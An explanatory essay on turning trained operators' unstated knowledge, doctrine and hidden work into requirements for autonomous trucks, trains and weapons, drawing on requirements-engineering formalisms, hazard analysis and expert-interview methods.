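# Turning Operators' Unstated Training and Doctrine into Requirements for Autonomous Systems

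## What trained operators supply that specifications leave out

An autonomous system is a machine that interprets its surroundings and chooses its own actions within a task that people have given it. Such machines are starting to take over work that used to need a trained operator, such as driving a supply truck or searching the seabed for mines. Whoever buys or builds one has to write down what it must do. For a crewed machine, that document can be fairly short because the operator brings training, military habits, common sense and some fear of a court martial, which contracts don't list. An autonomous system lacks what these provide unless someone identifies it and supplies it another way. Most of this work belongs to requirements engineering, the branch of software and systems engineering that establishes what a machine is supposed to achieve.

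Before the army issues a new rifle, safety authorities certify it, but the certificate covers few of the risks, as Tate and Sparrow (2018) describe in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*. (Both work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, or IDA, a nonprofit that does research for the US government.) The authorities check that the rifle will not explode in the operator's face, will not burn anyone in normal use, and sends its bullets only where the operator aims. They do not check whether a soldier might fire it at friendly troops, a thief might turn it on noncombatants, or somebody might wedge it into the hinges of a troop transport. The army deals with those risks by screening and training people, and nobody considers a rifle defective because it would fire at friendly troops if aimed at them.

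Armies now avoid many outcomes by screening and training their recruits. Tate and Sparrow argue that for a weapon that selects its own targets, designers will have to prevent many of those outcomes through the design. This creates negative requirements, which specify what must not happen. Most current programmes have almost no negative requirements outside safety and cybersecurity, and even those are handled by separate authorities as certificates to grant at the end. Negative requirements are also much harder to demonstrate than a positive capability.

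Engineers often use "requirement" and "specification" interchangeably, but the two are distinct here. A requirement is a checkable statement of what must be true in the world when the system is in use, such as "no bullet from this weapon hits a friendly soldier." A specification states what the machine itself must do so that the requirements come true, such as "the weapon fires only after a trigger pull of a certain force." A rifle can meet its specification in every detail and still fail the requirement, and normally the soldier using it prevents that failure.

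### What the crew of a supply truck brings

An army truck is a simpler case than a weapon. A crew of two is driving medical stores from a port to a field hospital when they come round a bend and find a crowd filling the road.

The crew draw on several kinds of guidance to decide what to do next. Doctrine is an armed force's official principles for how to act, which its members train to apply with judgement. From it, the crew might know that a halted truck makes an easy target and that they should keep moving where they can. Rules of engagement are orders on when and how soldiers may use force in a given operation, including whether the crew may fire a warning shot. The crew may also have heard the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state that subordinates act on when the plan no longer fits. If they know that the hospital needs the stores for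 surgery this evening, they know that a six-hour detour is useless. Tacit knowledge is knowledge a person uses but has not put into words, and may be unable to. An experienced driver uses it to recognise at a glance that the crowd is a funeral and not a riot.

Very little of this reaches the people who design trucks. They get a concept of operations, which describes how a system will be used, by whom and in what circumstances. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that these documents leave many concepts and assumptions unstated, because their writers count on human readers to infer them correctly. For an autonomous system, the guidebook calls for making that information explicit, both for the designer of the machine's behaviour and for the people who test it.

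Nobody writing a concept of operations for a crewed truck would add that the truck does not drive into people. If this is also left unstated for an autonomous truck, the designer may leave the behaviour out, and a tester who takes it for granted may never run the test that would expose the omission.

It is less clear how far anyone can follow the advice. The same guidebook says that complete requirements must cover both the available actions and the circumstances in which each is right or wrong, since an action that is desirable in one situation is often undesirable in another. It also acknowledges that nobody writing the requirements can know in full what scenarios the system will meet. The list of assumptions to make explicit therefore has no natural end. The practical aim has to be a list without dangerous omissions, which is a vaguer target than a complete list.

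The US military traditionally designs a machine, builds a prototype and then trains people to use it, so much can be left until training. If the first crews handle crowds badly, an instructor can change a lesson without changing the trucks. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, point out that the cognitive work trained humans used to supply must now be developed while engineers design and build the machine, because no personal training will follow. They therefore want operators, or close stand-ins for them, to take part in experiments early in development.

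Sparrow and colleagues expect developers to keep changing software for as long as a system is in service, so design time does not end at delivery. But each change has to go back through design and testing, which is slower and more expensive than a sergeant's spoken instruction. The work also falls to people who have not done it before. Tate and Sparrow observe that the offices that manage US weapons programmes traditionally have no authority over training or the concept of operations, both of which now become parts of the design. The Department of Defense also accepts that when a machine takes physical actions without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user towards the designer, the developer and the tester.

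### The argument in symbols

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson supplied the means to say exactly what goes missing, in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a page for students, collects the paper's definitions. The environment is the part of the real world that matters to the project, and the machine is the computer-based thing that developers will build and connect to it. Domain knowledge describes the environment as it is without the machine, or in spite of it. A requirement expresses what the customer wants, and a specification is a wish of a narrower sort, one that developers can implement directly. Write K for the domain knowledge, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The developers have done their job when

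K, S ⊢ R

where the symbol ⊢ means that the statement on its right follows by logic from the statements on its left.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives the same formula with E, for environment, in place of K, and requires that a reader be able to deduce R from the other two terms with no further knowledge of the environment. If readers have to add anything of their own to reach R, the argument is incomplete, and whatever they added is an unstated assumption. This is why Zave, looking back on the work, claims that the framework makes it possible to determine exactly what it means to finish the requirements work. This strong claim holds only if the statements in K are true, which logic cannot settle.

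So where is the operator? For Jackson, the pilot belongs to the environment of an aircraft's control system, along with the engines, the runway and the surrounding air. Logically that works. But air pressure does not get tired, and van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, an essay on Jackson's contributions, draws a line that is useful here. Some statements about the environment hold because of natural law. Others, which he calls expectations, prescribe behaviour that the machine has no means of enforcing, such as that a driver who wants to start will press the accelerator. An expectation may need measures to back it up, for instance a written procedure for people to follow. If the operator's behaviour comes out of K and gets a letter of its own, the formula for a crewed machine becomes

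K, H, S ⊢ R

with H describing what the operator does. Physics stands behind most of K. What stands behind H is the way an armed force selects, trains and disciplines its people.

The truck shows the formula at work. The figures here are only for illustration.

- R: the truck hits nobody.
- K: anyone in the truck's path is in plain view from 60 metres away and does not move towards it. With its brakes on, the truck loses 5 metres per second of speed every second.
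- H: on seeing people ahead, the driver presses the brake pedal while they are still at least 30 metres away, and holds it down.
- S: a governor keeps the truck to 50 km/h, and the brakes come on within 0.3 seconds of the driver pressing the pedal.

At 50 km/h the truck covers 13.9 metres a second, so it rolls about 4.2 metres before the brakes come on. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 13.9² / (2 × 5), which is about 19.3 metres. The truck therefore needs 23.5 metres to stop. The driver pressed the pedal at least 30 metres from the crowd, so the truck stops more than 6 metres short of it and R follows. H is a modest demand, because the driver has a little over two seconds between 60 metres and 30 to notice the people and react.

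If we remove the driver and change nothing else, K and S both remain true. S only covers what happens after somebody presses the pedal, and now nobody does, so the truck meets its specification even as it drives into the crowd at 50 km/h.

### Repairing the argument

Changing any one of its terms could repair the formula. The crew had to get the stores to the hospital by evening as well as brake when necessary, so R should include both. After stopping, the driver of a crewed truck might sound the horn, get out and talk to someone, creep forward as people make way, or turn round, and H included all of these actions too.

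Designers can strengthen the specification, S, by writing the driver's behaviour into the machine: whenever the detector reports a person in the path within 60 metres, the machine applies the brakes within 0.3 seconds. This is one of the two forms that Jackson allows in a specification, "whenever c is true cause e to occur within time t". (The other forbids e when c is true.) The machine must be able to evaluate c from events and states that it shares with the environment, so c can be "the detector reports a person" but not "a person is in the road". The proof then needs a new assumption about the world, that the detector reports a person whenever one is there. Assumptions of this kind can fail while every component works as designed. In van Lamsweerde's example, a car releases its own handbrake when the engine speed rises, on the assumption that the driver wants to set off. On a hot day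 the air conditioning starts and the engine speed rises, so the car releases the brake even though the driver doesn't want to move. He also suggests that an Airbus A320's landing accident at Warsaw may have come from a similar assumption, that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving along the runway. On a wet runway an aircraft can slide without its wheels turning.

Some of what the driver did may depend on conditions that an autonomous truck cannot detect. Jackson gives the example of a customer who wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot tell which passenger pressed which button, so no program can meet this requirement unless somebody changes the lift. A truck with cameras might similarly be unable to tell whether a crowd is hostile.

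Even where suitable conditions exist, engineers run into problems writing them down. The Department of Defense gives the example of a robot arm that has to avoid objects while grasping a tool. If the engineers specify everything, they write rules that conflict ("the arm shall not contact objects", "the arm shall grasp the tool"), or they forbid contact with a list of objects that cannot include everything the arm might encounter. If they remove whatever looks untestable, the designer has too little guidance. A truck ordered to keep away from people and to deliver to a busy hospital has the same problem.

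**Narrowing K.** The army could run the truck only on a fenced road that no pedestrian can enter. Narrowing the conditions makes K a stronger assumption. It now includes the absence of people on the road, so the collision half of R follows with little help from S. Engineers call the set of conditions in which a system may act by itself its operating domain. This option takes little design work, but few hospitals are at the end of fenced roads. Somebody also has to keep the new assumption true by maintaining the fence and guarding the gate, which brings back a little of H. The Department of Defense cautions that limiting the operating conditions to make requirements easier to state may still not yield adequate requirements. Developers and testers need a clear concept of operations in any case.

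One option is to weaken R. Van Lamsweerde observes that engineers can negotiate or weaken a statement of what people want, but never a statement of how the world is. They can relax the truck's delivery time, for example, but not its stopping distance. The new R might be that the truck hits nobody and delivers by evening unless people block the road, in which case it stops and waits. A plain braking rule and a decent detector would then meet most of the requirement. This can be the right choice, but it lets anyone stop the hospital's supplies by standing in the road, whereas a driver might have talked or edged a way through. The commander who is counting on those supplies should be the one who agrees to the weaker R, in writing. Otherwise the engineers will build to one requirement while the operation relies on another.

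One option is to keep part of H by having a remote supervisor make the decisions that nobody managed to write down. The truck can brake by itself and call the supervisor, who studies the pictures and tells it to wait, creep forward or turn back. This reduces H to something like "the supervisor answers within two minutes and chooses as a trained driver would". That is still an expectation, and relying on a shorter one is not always safer.

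Sparrow and colleagues discuss two kinds of accident from 2018 in which a small human role failed. Teslas in the semi-autonomous Autopilot mode ran into stationary fire trucks at more than 50 miles an hour. Radar on a moving car gives many false alarms for stationary objects, so the designers had the system ignore such returns and left those obstacles to the driver. The drivers were distracted and had their hands off the wheel. An Uber test car also killed a pedestrian at night with a safety driver aboard to catch the car's mistakes, and video suggested that this driver was distracted too. Sparrow and colleagues wrote while federal investigators were still working, and offered their account only as a possible explanation. It relies on the much older and better established finding that people are bad at staying alert for long periods with nothing to do. They conclude that designers should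 fit the machine's error rates to a role that humans can perform reliably, and that until a machine can do without the human, the best design will not usually be the one with the smallest human role.

For the truck, that favours a supervisor who answers calls over one who watches an empty road for eight hours in case the detector misses somebody. But the truck won't call about a crowd that its detector misses, so this repair still depends on a strengthened S.

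A real programme would probably mix all four, with a truck that brakes for people, keeps to surveyed roads, calls a supervisor when something blocks it, and sometimes arrives late. With the formula, the programme has to account for each piece of the old H, including the pieces it has decided to do without.

### A premise that was never certain

H was never a guarantee, so the machine does not have to supply one. Drivers look away, and screening lets through some recruits it should have stopped. Tate and Sparrow remark that nobody even tries to demonstrate that an infantryman will never shoot a civilian. They note that the practical standard for machines is also reasonable confidence, not proof.

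The formula can accommodate this. If K, H and S together entail R, then R can fail only when at least one of them fails, so

P(R fails) ≤ P(K fails) + P(H fails) + P(S fails).

Suppose a driver brakes too late in one of every 100,000 encounters with people on the road. The uncrewed truck removes that risk but adds two others, the chance that its braking software fails and the chance that its detector misses someone. If those two chances add up to less than one in 100,000, the upper bound on the risk is lower, and nobody has to prove that the truck can never hit a person. An army can't make this comparison if it has never measured how often its drivers brake late. Van Lamsweerde also warns that such arguments get much more complicated when requirements take the form "in at least X% of the cases", and that few methods exist to help.

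Matching the drivers' average may not be enough, either. Sparrow and colleagues point out that machines with the same design and training data are likely to fail in the same ways, possibly at the same moment. A careless driver endangers the people in front of one truck, but if the detector cannot recognise people sitting on the ground, every truck in the fleet has that fault on the same day, and an average over many encounters will not show it. Tate and Sparrow also expect outsiders to demand more of the machine than they did of the soldier. They think a programme will have to persuade people outside its own office that catastrophic failures not yet identified are extremely rare.

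The inequality also understates the human driver's contribution. It counts H only as another possible source of failure, but a good driver often preserves R after something else has failed. If the brakes fade on a long hill, S has failed, but the driver can shift to a lower gear and steer for the bank. If the map is out of date, K has failed, but the driver can ask a farmer for directions. A crewed truck therefore has some safety margin that does not appear in its specification or in the H that anyone would write for it, and an uncrewed truck built to match that H would lack this margin. Accident reports will reveal little about the size of the margin, because when a driver recovers from a failure there is usually no accident to report.

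## Finding out what operators know and do

The people who automate a machine have to document everything its operator contributes, because nobody has needed such a document before. They can list the ways the machine's decisions could do harm and ask what has prevented each one so far. They can also watch operators at work and question them about particular events. A programme needs both methods, because an analyst at a desk is unlikely to think of cues such as the smell of hot brakes, while a driver describing her day is unlikely to mention a disaster that has never come close to happening.

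### Turning published worries into questions

Much of the material for the work from above is already in print. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, collected it for the Center for Naval Analyses, which does research for the US Navy. They and a small team read almost 200 documents, including military targeting doctrine, national AI strategies, papers on self-driving cars and facial recognition, and the publications of campaigners who want a ban on autonomous weapons. They copied out 4,641 separate concerns, removed duplicates largely by hand, split entries that held more than one thought, and deleted whatever did not fit their purpose. That left 565 "risk elements" in 13 groups. (An abstract on the report's documentation page gives 559, but the executive summary and the body give 565.)

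Each risk element is a question, usually with a yes-or-no answer. One is whether the system can recognise symbols that mark protected people and objects, such as a Red Cross or Red Crescent. An engineer can reword this as a contract clause stating that the system "shall recognize" those symbols. A programme manager would discard the elements that do not apply and divide the rest into requirements the system must meet and those it should meet if resources allow. Commanders inherit the risks that the programme leaves untreated and can use the same questions as a checklist before an operation.

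Rewording a question as a "shall" sentence does not always produce something testable. Another of the questions is whether the system will respond only to instructions that follow the commander's intent. It is just as easy to reword, but nobody can test the result until someone has defined what following the intent involves. Stumborg and colleagues describe their elements as measurable and testable, which is fair for the Red Cross question but doubtful for this one.

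The team dropped concerns that autonomy does not introduce, concerns that are neither legal nor ethical, and concerns that nobody could measure, test or otherwise act on. This made sense for people drafting contract terms, but an experienced operator's vague worry may be the only sign of something important that nobody has yet stated precisely. A programme that borrows the method should keep its untestable items in a separate file and take them to the operators.

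The list is also unranked. Only two of the almost 200 documents mentioned the ability to recognise an act of surrender, which Stumborg and colleagues consider clearly important in many scenarios, so they refused to treat frequency as a measure of importance. Something else just as important may appear in none of the documents. The team sent its results to defence experts who review, test and try out such systems. Some of their comments conflicted, and the team had no authority to settle the disagreements, so someone still needs to take responsibility for the concerns on the list.

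### Taking the driver out of the control loop

Unlike a list drawn from the literature, which covers autonomous systems in general, hazard analysis covers one machine doing one job. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She treats an accident as a loss of control over a process, which can happen even when no part breaks. The driverless truck, for example, met its specification and still drove into the crowd.

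In the first of STPA's four steps, analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. For the army supply truck, the losses are that someone gets hurt and that the hospital goes without its stores. One hazard is that the truck is moving towards a person who is inside its stopping distance. Another, which hardly exists when a crew is aboard, is that the truck has stopped with its load and nobody who could help knows about it.

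Next, they draw the control structure, with a box for everyone and everything that gives or receives commands. Downward arrows show commands and upward arrows show feedback. The dispatcher gives the driver a route and a deadline. The driver steers, brakes and sounds the horn, and gets feedback from the view of the road, the noise of the engine and the feel of the pedal.

For an automated truck, it helps to draw this diagram with the driver included and then erase the driver. Every arrow that touched the driver's box is now unconnected at one end, which shows where a person or system has to take over a job such as deciding when to sound the horn or noticing a failing wheel bearing. Analysts who draw the automated truck from scratch are unlikely to see these gaps, because they will connect only the boxes they have thought of.

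The diagram also needs the right boundaries. In *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Frizell and Weir (2024) discuss warships on which designers think they have automated a complete task without properly considering where it ends. They admit that any boundary is partly subjective, because each system sits inside a larger one. For the truck, "drive to the hospital" may include persuading the guard to open the gate and finding someone to sign for the stores.

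In the third step, analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. STPA lists four ways, and the table applies them to two things the driver used to do.

| How the command can be unsafe | Braking | Creeping forward through a crowd |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | The truck does not brake for a person lying in the road | The truck stays put after people have made way |
| It does harm when given | The truck brakes hard on an icy bend | The truck creeps towards people who have no room to move |
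| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The truck brakes when it no longer has room to stop | The truck moves before it sounds the horn |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The truck releases the brake while a child is in front of the bumper | The truck keeps creeping after someone has fallen |

Finally, the analysts work out how each of these could happen. The controller may have a wrong picture of the world, its feedback may be late or missing, or the truck may fail to carry out a correct command. For example, a camera mounted high on the cab can't see the child in front of the bumper. The driver couldn't either, but he remembered watching the child walk round to the front, or he sent his mate out to look. Drivers keep track of people who have gone out of sight, and this isn't in any truck specification. A candidate requirement is that nobody is in the space in front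 of the bumper when the truck moves off.

Safeguards that stay in place need the same treatment, because their designers may have assumed there would be a driver. Europe's Rail's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026), a study of automatic train operation, identified existing railway safeguards that could make up for failures of the new automated functions. One was automatic train protection, an independent system that prevents a train from exceeding its permitted speed. Engineers had designed these safeguards for manually operated trains, so the study also estimated how well they would work on automated ones. At the hospital, a guard's raised hand would no longer be a safeguard if the automated truck did not recognise the gesture.

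All this depends on what the analysts drew. If none of them knows that drivers listen to the wheel bearings, the diagram has no arrow for that feedback, so removing the driver leaves no unconnected arrow to show what is missing.

### Work that leaves no record

The next places to look are manuals and training standards. Stumborg and colleagues point out that armed forces specify the knowledge, skills and abilities they require of the people they recruit. An analyst should obtain those standards early, but they will still be incomplete. Evidence from airline flying shows such gaps, even though few occupations write down more of their procedures than airline pilots do.

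In its 2013 report, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group of US regulators, industry and researchers reviewed accidents, incidents, interviews and observations of ordinary airline flights. The observations came from Line Operations Safety Audits, in which trained observers ride in the cockpit. Aircraft malfunctions posed a threat in 20% of normal flights and bad weather in almost 60%. Only one flight in ten followed the plan the crew had originally entered into the flight management computer.

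The group defines a "threat" as anything that can make the operation more complex and potentially reduce safety margins. The 20% figure shows how often crews have something to deal with on flights that never produce an accident report. It does not mean that one flight in five would have crashed without its pilots. Aircraft have backup systems, and crews handle most malfunctions with a checklist written for the purpose.

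Manuals have no checklist for some failures. In 2005 a software fault on a Malaysian Boeing 777 let the flight computers use data from a sensor already known to be faulty, and the aircraft's documents gave the crew no specific instructions for what followed. In 2008 both engines of a British Airways 777 lost power at low height on the approach to Heathrow. Investigators called the situation unprecedented and credited the crew with keeping the aircraft under control until it hit the ground. For either case, an inventory drawn from the manuals would contain only general airmanship.

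Even where a procedure exists, crews may keep the flight safe by doing things it doesn't require. Some crews correctly called out and cross-checked every change in the autopilot's mode but still misunderstood what the aircraft would do. The crews who avoided this confusion thought ahead and briefed each other beyond what the procedures required. In a Boeing survey that the working group cites, 42% of pilots said they learned the operational use of the flight management system while flying the line, and 62% said they needed three to twelve months of line flying to become comfortable with it.

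The working group also describes regulatory approvals that record what pilots contribute. Regulators sometimes approve an operation with less precise equipment because they assume that a pilot will compensate for it. For instance, they may accept a pilot checking a map to confirm the aircraft's position at the start of the take-off roll, instead of a system that updates the position automatically. Anyone automating a machine should search its approval files for such assumptions, since each one identifies a task that will need to be reassigned.

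Otherwise the record is lopsided. The working group complains that investigators study pilots' errors closely while hardly anyone collects data on the actions that prevent trouble. But more than 60% of the accident reports it reviewed cited a mistake in handling the aircraft manually. Observers will therefore see bad habits along with good ones, so a list of what operators do can't be used directly as requirements for a machine.

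Railways have looked harder for this hidden work because several of them want to run trains without drivers. *Hidden roles of the train driver* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2011) reports three linked studies of the Helsinki metro, which was then due to be fully automated in 2014, with staff watching from a control room. The drivers did much more than run the train and work the doors. They anticipated and interpreted events around the train, and acted as a link between the other people who keep the metro running. A related paper, *Unraveling Metro Train Driver's Work*, combined interviews, observation and a workshop. Drivers described watching some people with special care, including children, passengers with skateboards or wheelchairs, and anyone who seemed drunk.

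Researchers can also find evidence of what operators do in records kept for other purposes. For *Challenges with Driverless and Unattended Train Operations*, Jansson (2023) read train delay logs and sorted drivers' actions during unplanned events into six categories: detecting, reporting, inspecting, adjusting, managing passengers and responding to train orders. The most common was detecting a problem, which drivers did by sight, hearing, touch and smell. This suggests fitting sensors, though Jansson thinks the harder problem is turning all the sensor data into an accurate judgement of the fault.

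A driver who smells burning and prevents a delay may leave no entry in the delay logs, so the logs are better evidence of which tasks exist than of how often drivers perform them.

### Asking about one event

Most of what remains is in operators' heads, and when asked how they do their job, they usually give an answer close to the manual. Experts mostly judge by quickly recognising familiar patterns, without working through the contributing factors, so they may be unable to explain their judgments in general terms. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for drawing out what they know. Analysts study the documents, choose the decisions that matter, interview or observe several experts about concrete cases, and write up the cues, choices and reasons. The experts then correct the draft, and the analysts combine the accounts.

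One of these is the critical decision method, which Gary Klein and colleagues developed in the 1980s in work that included studies of fire commanders. An interviewer goes over a single event four times. The following invented interview shows the method used with an army driver who has twelve years' experience.

The interviewer first asks a driver for an occasion when his experience made a difference and a newer driver might have acted otherwise. The driver remembers stopping his truck 300 metres short of a village, although his orders didn't tell him to. A patrol later found a bomb under the road.

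On the second pass, the interviewer and the driver build a timeline. At 7.52 the truck came over a ridge and the driver saw the village. At 7.53 he lifted his foot off the accelerator, and at 7.54 he stopped and called in. When the interviewer reads this back, the driver adds that he told his mate to stop talking before he slowed down. So he decided something in the minute after the ridge, but he can only say that the place felt wrong.

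In the third pass, the interviewer returns to that minute and asks the operator what he could see and what he had expected to see. He says the village was quiet. When asked what he is comparing it with, he explains that Thursday is market day, and on other Thursdays the stalls were open by half past seven and children were at the water pump. He had thought of driving through fast but rejected the idea because the street is too narrow to turn round in.

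On the last pass the interviewer changes the facts. If it had been Friday at prayer time, the operator says, an empty street would have meant nothing. In heavy rain the stalls would have been shut, but he would have expected people under the awnings. With blood aboard for a patient in surgery, he would still have stopped, but would have asked to take the river road instead of waiting for a patrol. A new driver would have looked for armed men, seen none and carried on.

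The interviewer can now write a candidate requirement: if far fewer people are in a settlement's streets than is usual for that day and hour, no truck enters until a person has cleared it. She also records the exceptions for prayers and rain, and the reason for the requirement, that residents may be staying away because they know about an attack. Someone still has to put a number on "far fewer" and find out what is usual.

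She should not trust the requirement yet. The driver knows what happened, and people who know the outcome tend to remember the warning signs as clearer than they were. She therefore asks how often he has stopped for an empty street and found nothing. If he has done so forty times, the requirement may cause forty delays for each bomb it avoids, and a commander should see that figure before adopting it. She also needs to hear from other drivers who use the same road.

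*Beyond object identification* (Müller and Schmidt, 2024) makes the last pass the main part of the interview. Müller and Schmidt showed 33 German train drivers 15 still pictures each of possible collisions, such as a pram on the rails, a tree leaning over the line and people waiting on a platform. For each picture, the drivers said how dangerous the situation was and why, then what would make it less or more dangerous. Müller and Schmidt chose still pictures because drivers watching a video could see how fast someone was walking and might take it for granted, whereas with a still picture they had to mention it.

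The interviews yielded 11,741 coded statements, an average of 23.7 per driver for each picture. Earlier researchers had mostly studied where drivers look or how soon they notice an object, but these drivers also reasoned about what people were doing and what they knew or intended. In other interviews that Müller and Schmidt review, drivers worry less about track workers standing near the rails than about children, because workers are trained to move away. A car on a level crossing can be less of a danger than one still approaching at speed, because the first will be gone by the time the train arrives. A detector that reports only "person" or "car" and a position does not provide enough information to make these distinctions.

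Drivers varied in how much they said, from 3 to 68 statements per picture. The number had almost no relation to years of experience (the correlation was -0.028), so a programme that interviews only its most senior operator may have picked someone who says very little. Müller and Schmidt's data show what drivers mention when asked about a picture, which may differ from what guides them in the cab. The analysis also left out the actions drivers said they would take, such as braking or sounding the whistle, so it gives engineers a rich list of cues but not how the train should respond to them.

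The format of the interview seems to matter a lot. Müller and Schmidt mention an earlier study that used the critical decision method with groups of train drivers and reported only one to six cues per incident. The two studies cannot be compared directly because cues and coded statements are different units, but six cues would be very little to base a requirement on.

The Federal Railroad Administration (2021) reports another way to get experts talking. Researchers wanted to find the cues that experienced freight engineers (train drivers) use at particular places and times along a route. They paired the engineers with novices who knew very little about railways, and had each pair drive two routes as the crew of a freight train. A novice can ask about things that another engineer would find too obvious to mention.

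### How much experts leave out

Richard Clark, David Feldon, Maura Sullivan and their colleagues have studied these omissions, notably among surgeons. Surgeons described how to carry out a procedure, and the researchers compared each description with a fuller account they had assembled through cognitive task analysis with several surgeons. Individual surgeons left out a large share of the steps and were especially likely to leave out decisions. These surgeons also taught, so their trainees had presumably been filling the gaps by watching.

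The comparison probably understates the problem. The fuller account also comes from surgeons, so any step they all took for granted is missing from both accounts. The quality of the fuller account also depends on the interviewers' skill, and a surgeon who leaves a step out of a description may still perform it in the operating theatre.

A little arithmetic shows why more interviews help with some omissions and not with others. Suppose each expert leaves out a given item with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that all n experts leave it out is

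qⁿ

If the chance q that an expert fails to mention an item is one half, four experts will all miss it only one time in sixteen. But if the item seems too obvious to mention, q might be 0.95. Four experts would then all miss it 81% of the time, and twenty would all miss it 36% of the time. Experts who trained together tend to share blind spots, so the real figures would be worse. For these items, it is better to lower q by changing how the question is asked, such as by bringing in a novice, showing a picture or asking a "what if" question, than to book a fifth interview of the same kind.

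### What an interviewer can hope to recover

No form of question will recover everything. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the sharpness of the turn needed is roughly proportional to the angle of lean divided by the square of the speed:

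curvature ∝ angle / speed²

Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not help anyone to ride.

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), argued that the phrase "tacit knowledge" covers three kinds of knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but haven't, because nobody has asked, they want to keep it to themselves, or they assume everyone already knows it. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as a cyclist's balance. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living and working among its members. Knowing how to drive in a particular city is partly collective, since it includes knowing how much room other drivers expect and when a flash of the headlights means "after you".

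Interviews work best on relational knowledge. The army driver could explain market day once somebody asked him what he was comparing the quiet with. Most of what a good interviewer learns will be of this kind, and a programme has little excuse for missing it.

An interviewer can find out when operators use a bodily skill and what they are trying to achieve, but should not expect them to explain how they do it. It is better to measure the skill itself. In *Evaluating train drivers' performance to inform the development of automatic train operation* (2025), 43 train drivers drove a simulator and reacted to stationary objects on the track that varied in size and in contrast with the background. A designer can use results like these to learn how well people actually see, rather than how well they believe they see. *The use of human senses by train drivers to detect abnormalities* instead uses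 dispatchers' written descriptions of disruptions to work out which sense the driver had relied on and in what situation.

A machine doesn't have to perform a skill the way a person does. An engineer can use Polanyi's formula for balancing a bicycle to build one that balances itself, even though the formula is useless to a cyclist, and Collins accepts that machines can take over bodily skills in this way. If an experienced operator feels a worn bearing through the seat, a vibration sensor may detect it as well or better, provided someone has learned that the operator relies on what they feel through the seat.

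Collective knowledge is the hardest to recover. An interviewer can write down that market day is Thursday and that the street empties for Friday prayers, but the village may move its market, and next month an empty street may mean a football match. The driver keeps up because he talks to people. A truck with last year's list would go on applying it. Any requirement that rests on such knowledge therefore needs someone to keep it current, or the decision has to stay with a person who belongs to the community or deals with it regularly. Collins thought that machines would not acquire this kind of knowledge without becoming part of social life. Whether systems that learn from huge quantities of human writing have weakened his argument is disputed, but even a model trained on a great deal of text about markets will lack the information that this village moved its market last week unless someone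 supplies it.

### Two attempts to write experts into rules

In the 1970s, Stanford researchers built MYCIN, a program to diagnose bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. They got its knowledge from physicians and wrote it as several hundred rules of the form "if these findings hold, then there is evidence for this conclusion". MYCIN performed well enough that William Clancey tried to use its rules to teach medical students. This was hard, and his paper "The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System" (1983) explains why.

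One rule in MYCIN treats alcoholism as evidence for a certain infection, but first checks that the patient is over 17. The order of these conditions makes no logical difference, but it stopped MYCIN from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic. Whoever wrote the rule knew that this would be a silly question, but expressed that knowledge only by putting the age condition first. A reader can't tell from the rule that the order matters or why.

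Another rule bars the program from prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing teeth and bones and can stain the teeth permanently. A doctor who knows this can break the rule when a child's life is at stake, but a student or a program that has only the rule cannot judge how much harm breaking it would do. Clancey found that the rules also left out the physicians' strategy, such as which possibilities to consider first and when to stop looking, though the way the rule writers had arranged the conditions partly reproduced its effect.

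So an inventory can contain an expert's conclusions but omit what made them sensible. For each entry, a programme should record the reason, the event it came from and the circumstances in which the expert would act differently. Someone would soon delete the market-day requirement as superstition if the reason for it were not recorded.

TacAir-Soar, a program that flew simulated military aircraft in large training exercises, shows how much explicit rules can do when a project puts enough work into them. "Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation" (1999), by Randolph Jones, John Laird and colleagues, describes the program. Its developers used thousands of rules to encode what they had learned from military pilots and from doctrine. They arranged the rules under goals, so that a mission broke down into tasks such as intercepting an enemy aircraft, and those into smaller tasks.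 This made partly explicit the strategy that had been implicit in MYCIN's rules. The simulated pilots could fly with a wingman, talk on the radio and change their plans when the situation changed.

TacAir-Soar is good evidence that fighter pilots can state a great deal of what they know. Combat flying makes this easier because its doctrine is unusually complete and pilots spend hours reviewing each flight. The simulator also helped by supplying other aircraft and radar contacts to the program as ready-made data, so no rule had to recognize an aircraft by sight. An autonomous supply truck would have to tell from camera images whether a crowd ahead was a funeral or a riot before it could apply any rule about funerals.

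### Language models as interviewers

Interviews take experts' time, and writing them up takes even longer. A language model could do some of this work. It can draft hundreds of "what if" questions, compare twenty transcripts to find cues that only one driver mentioned, or list what the writer of a concept of operations seems to have assumed. It might also conduct the interviews. It can ask "compared with what?" as often as needed, and an operator may find it less embarrassing to explain something obvious to a machine than to a colleague.

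A model that interviews operators should be judged on its recall, the share of the relevant requirements it uncovers. To measure this, researchers need to know the full list in advance. They might have someone play a driver who knows forty facts and reveals each one only when a question touches on it, then count how many the model draws out. If it finds thirty, its recall is 75%. They should also count the requirements it invents, since a model that proposes a thousand could have very high recall but leave operators to sort through mostly false ones. A human interviewer should be tested on the same forty facts so that researchers can judge whether 75% is good.

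A test like this measures only relational knowledge, one of Collins's three kinds, because all forty facts had been put into words before the interview began. A high score is a good reason to let a model ask the first round of questions. It is not evidence that the model would discover a habit that neither the driver nor the researchers had ever noticed, such as listening to the bearings, so someone still has to ride in the truck to find such habits.

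## Turning words of judgement into measurable limits

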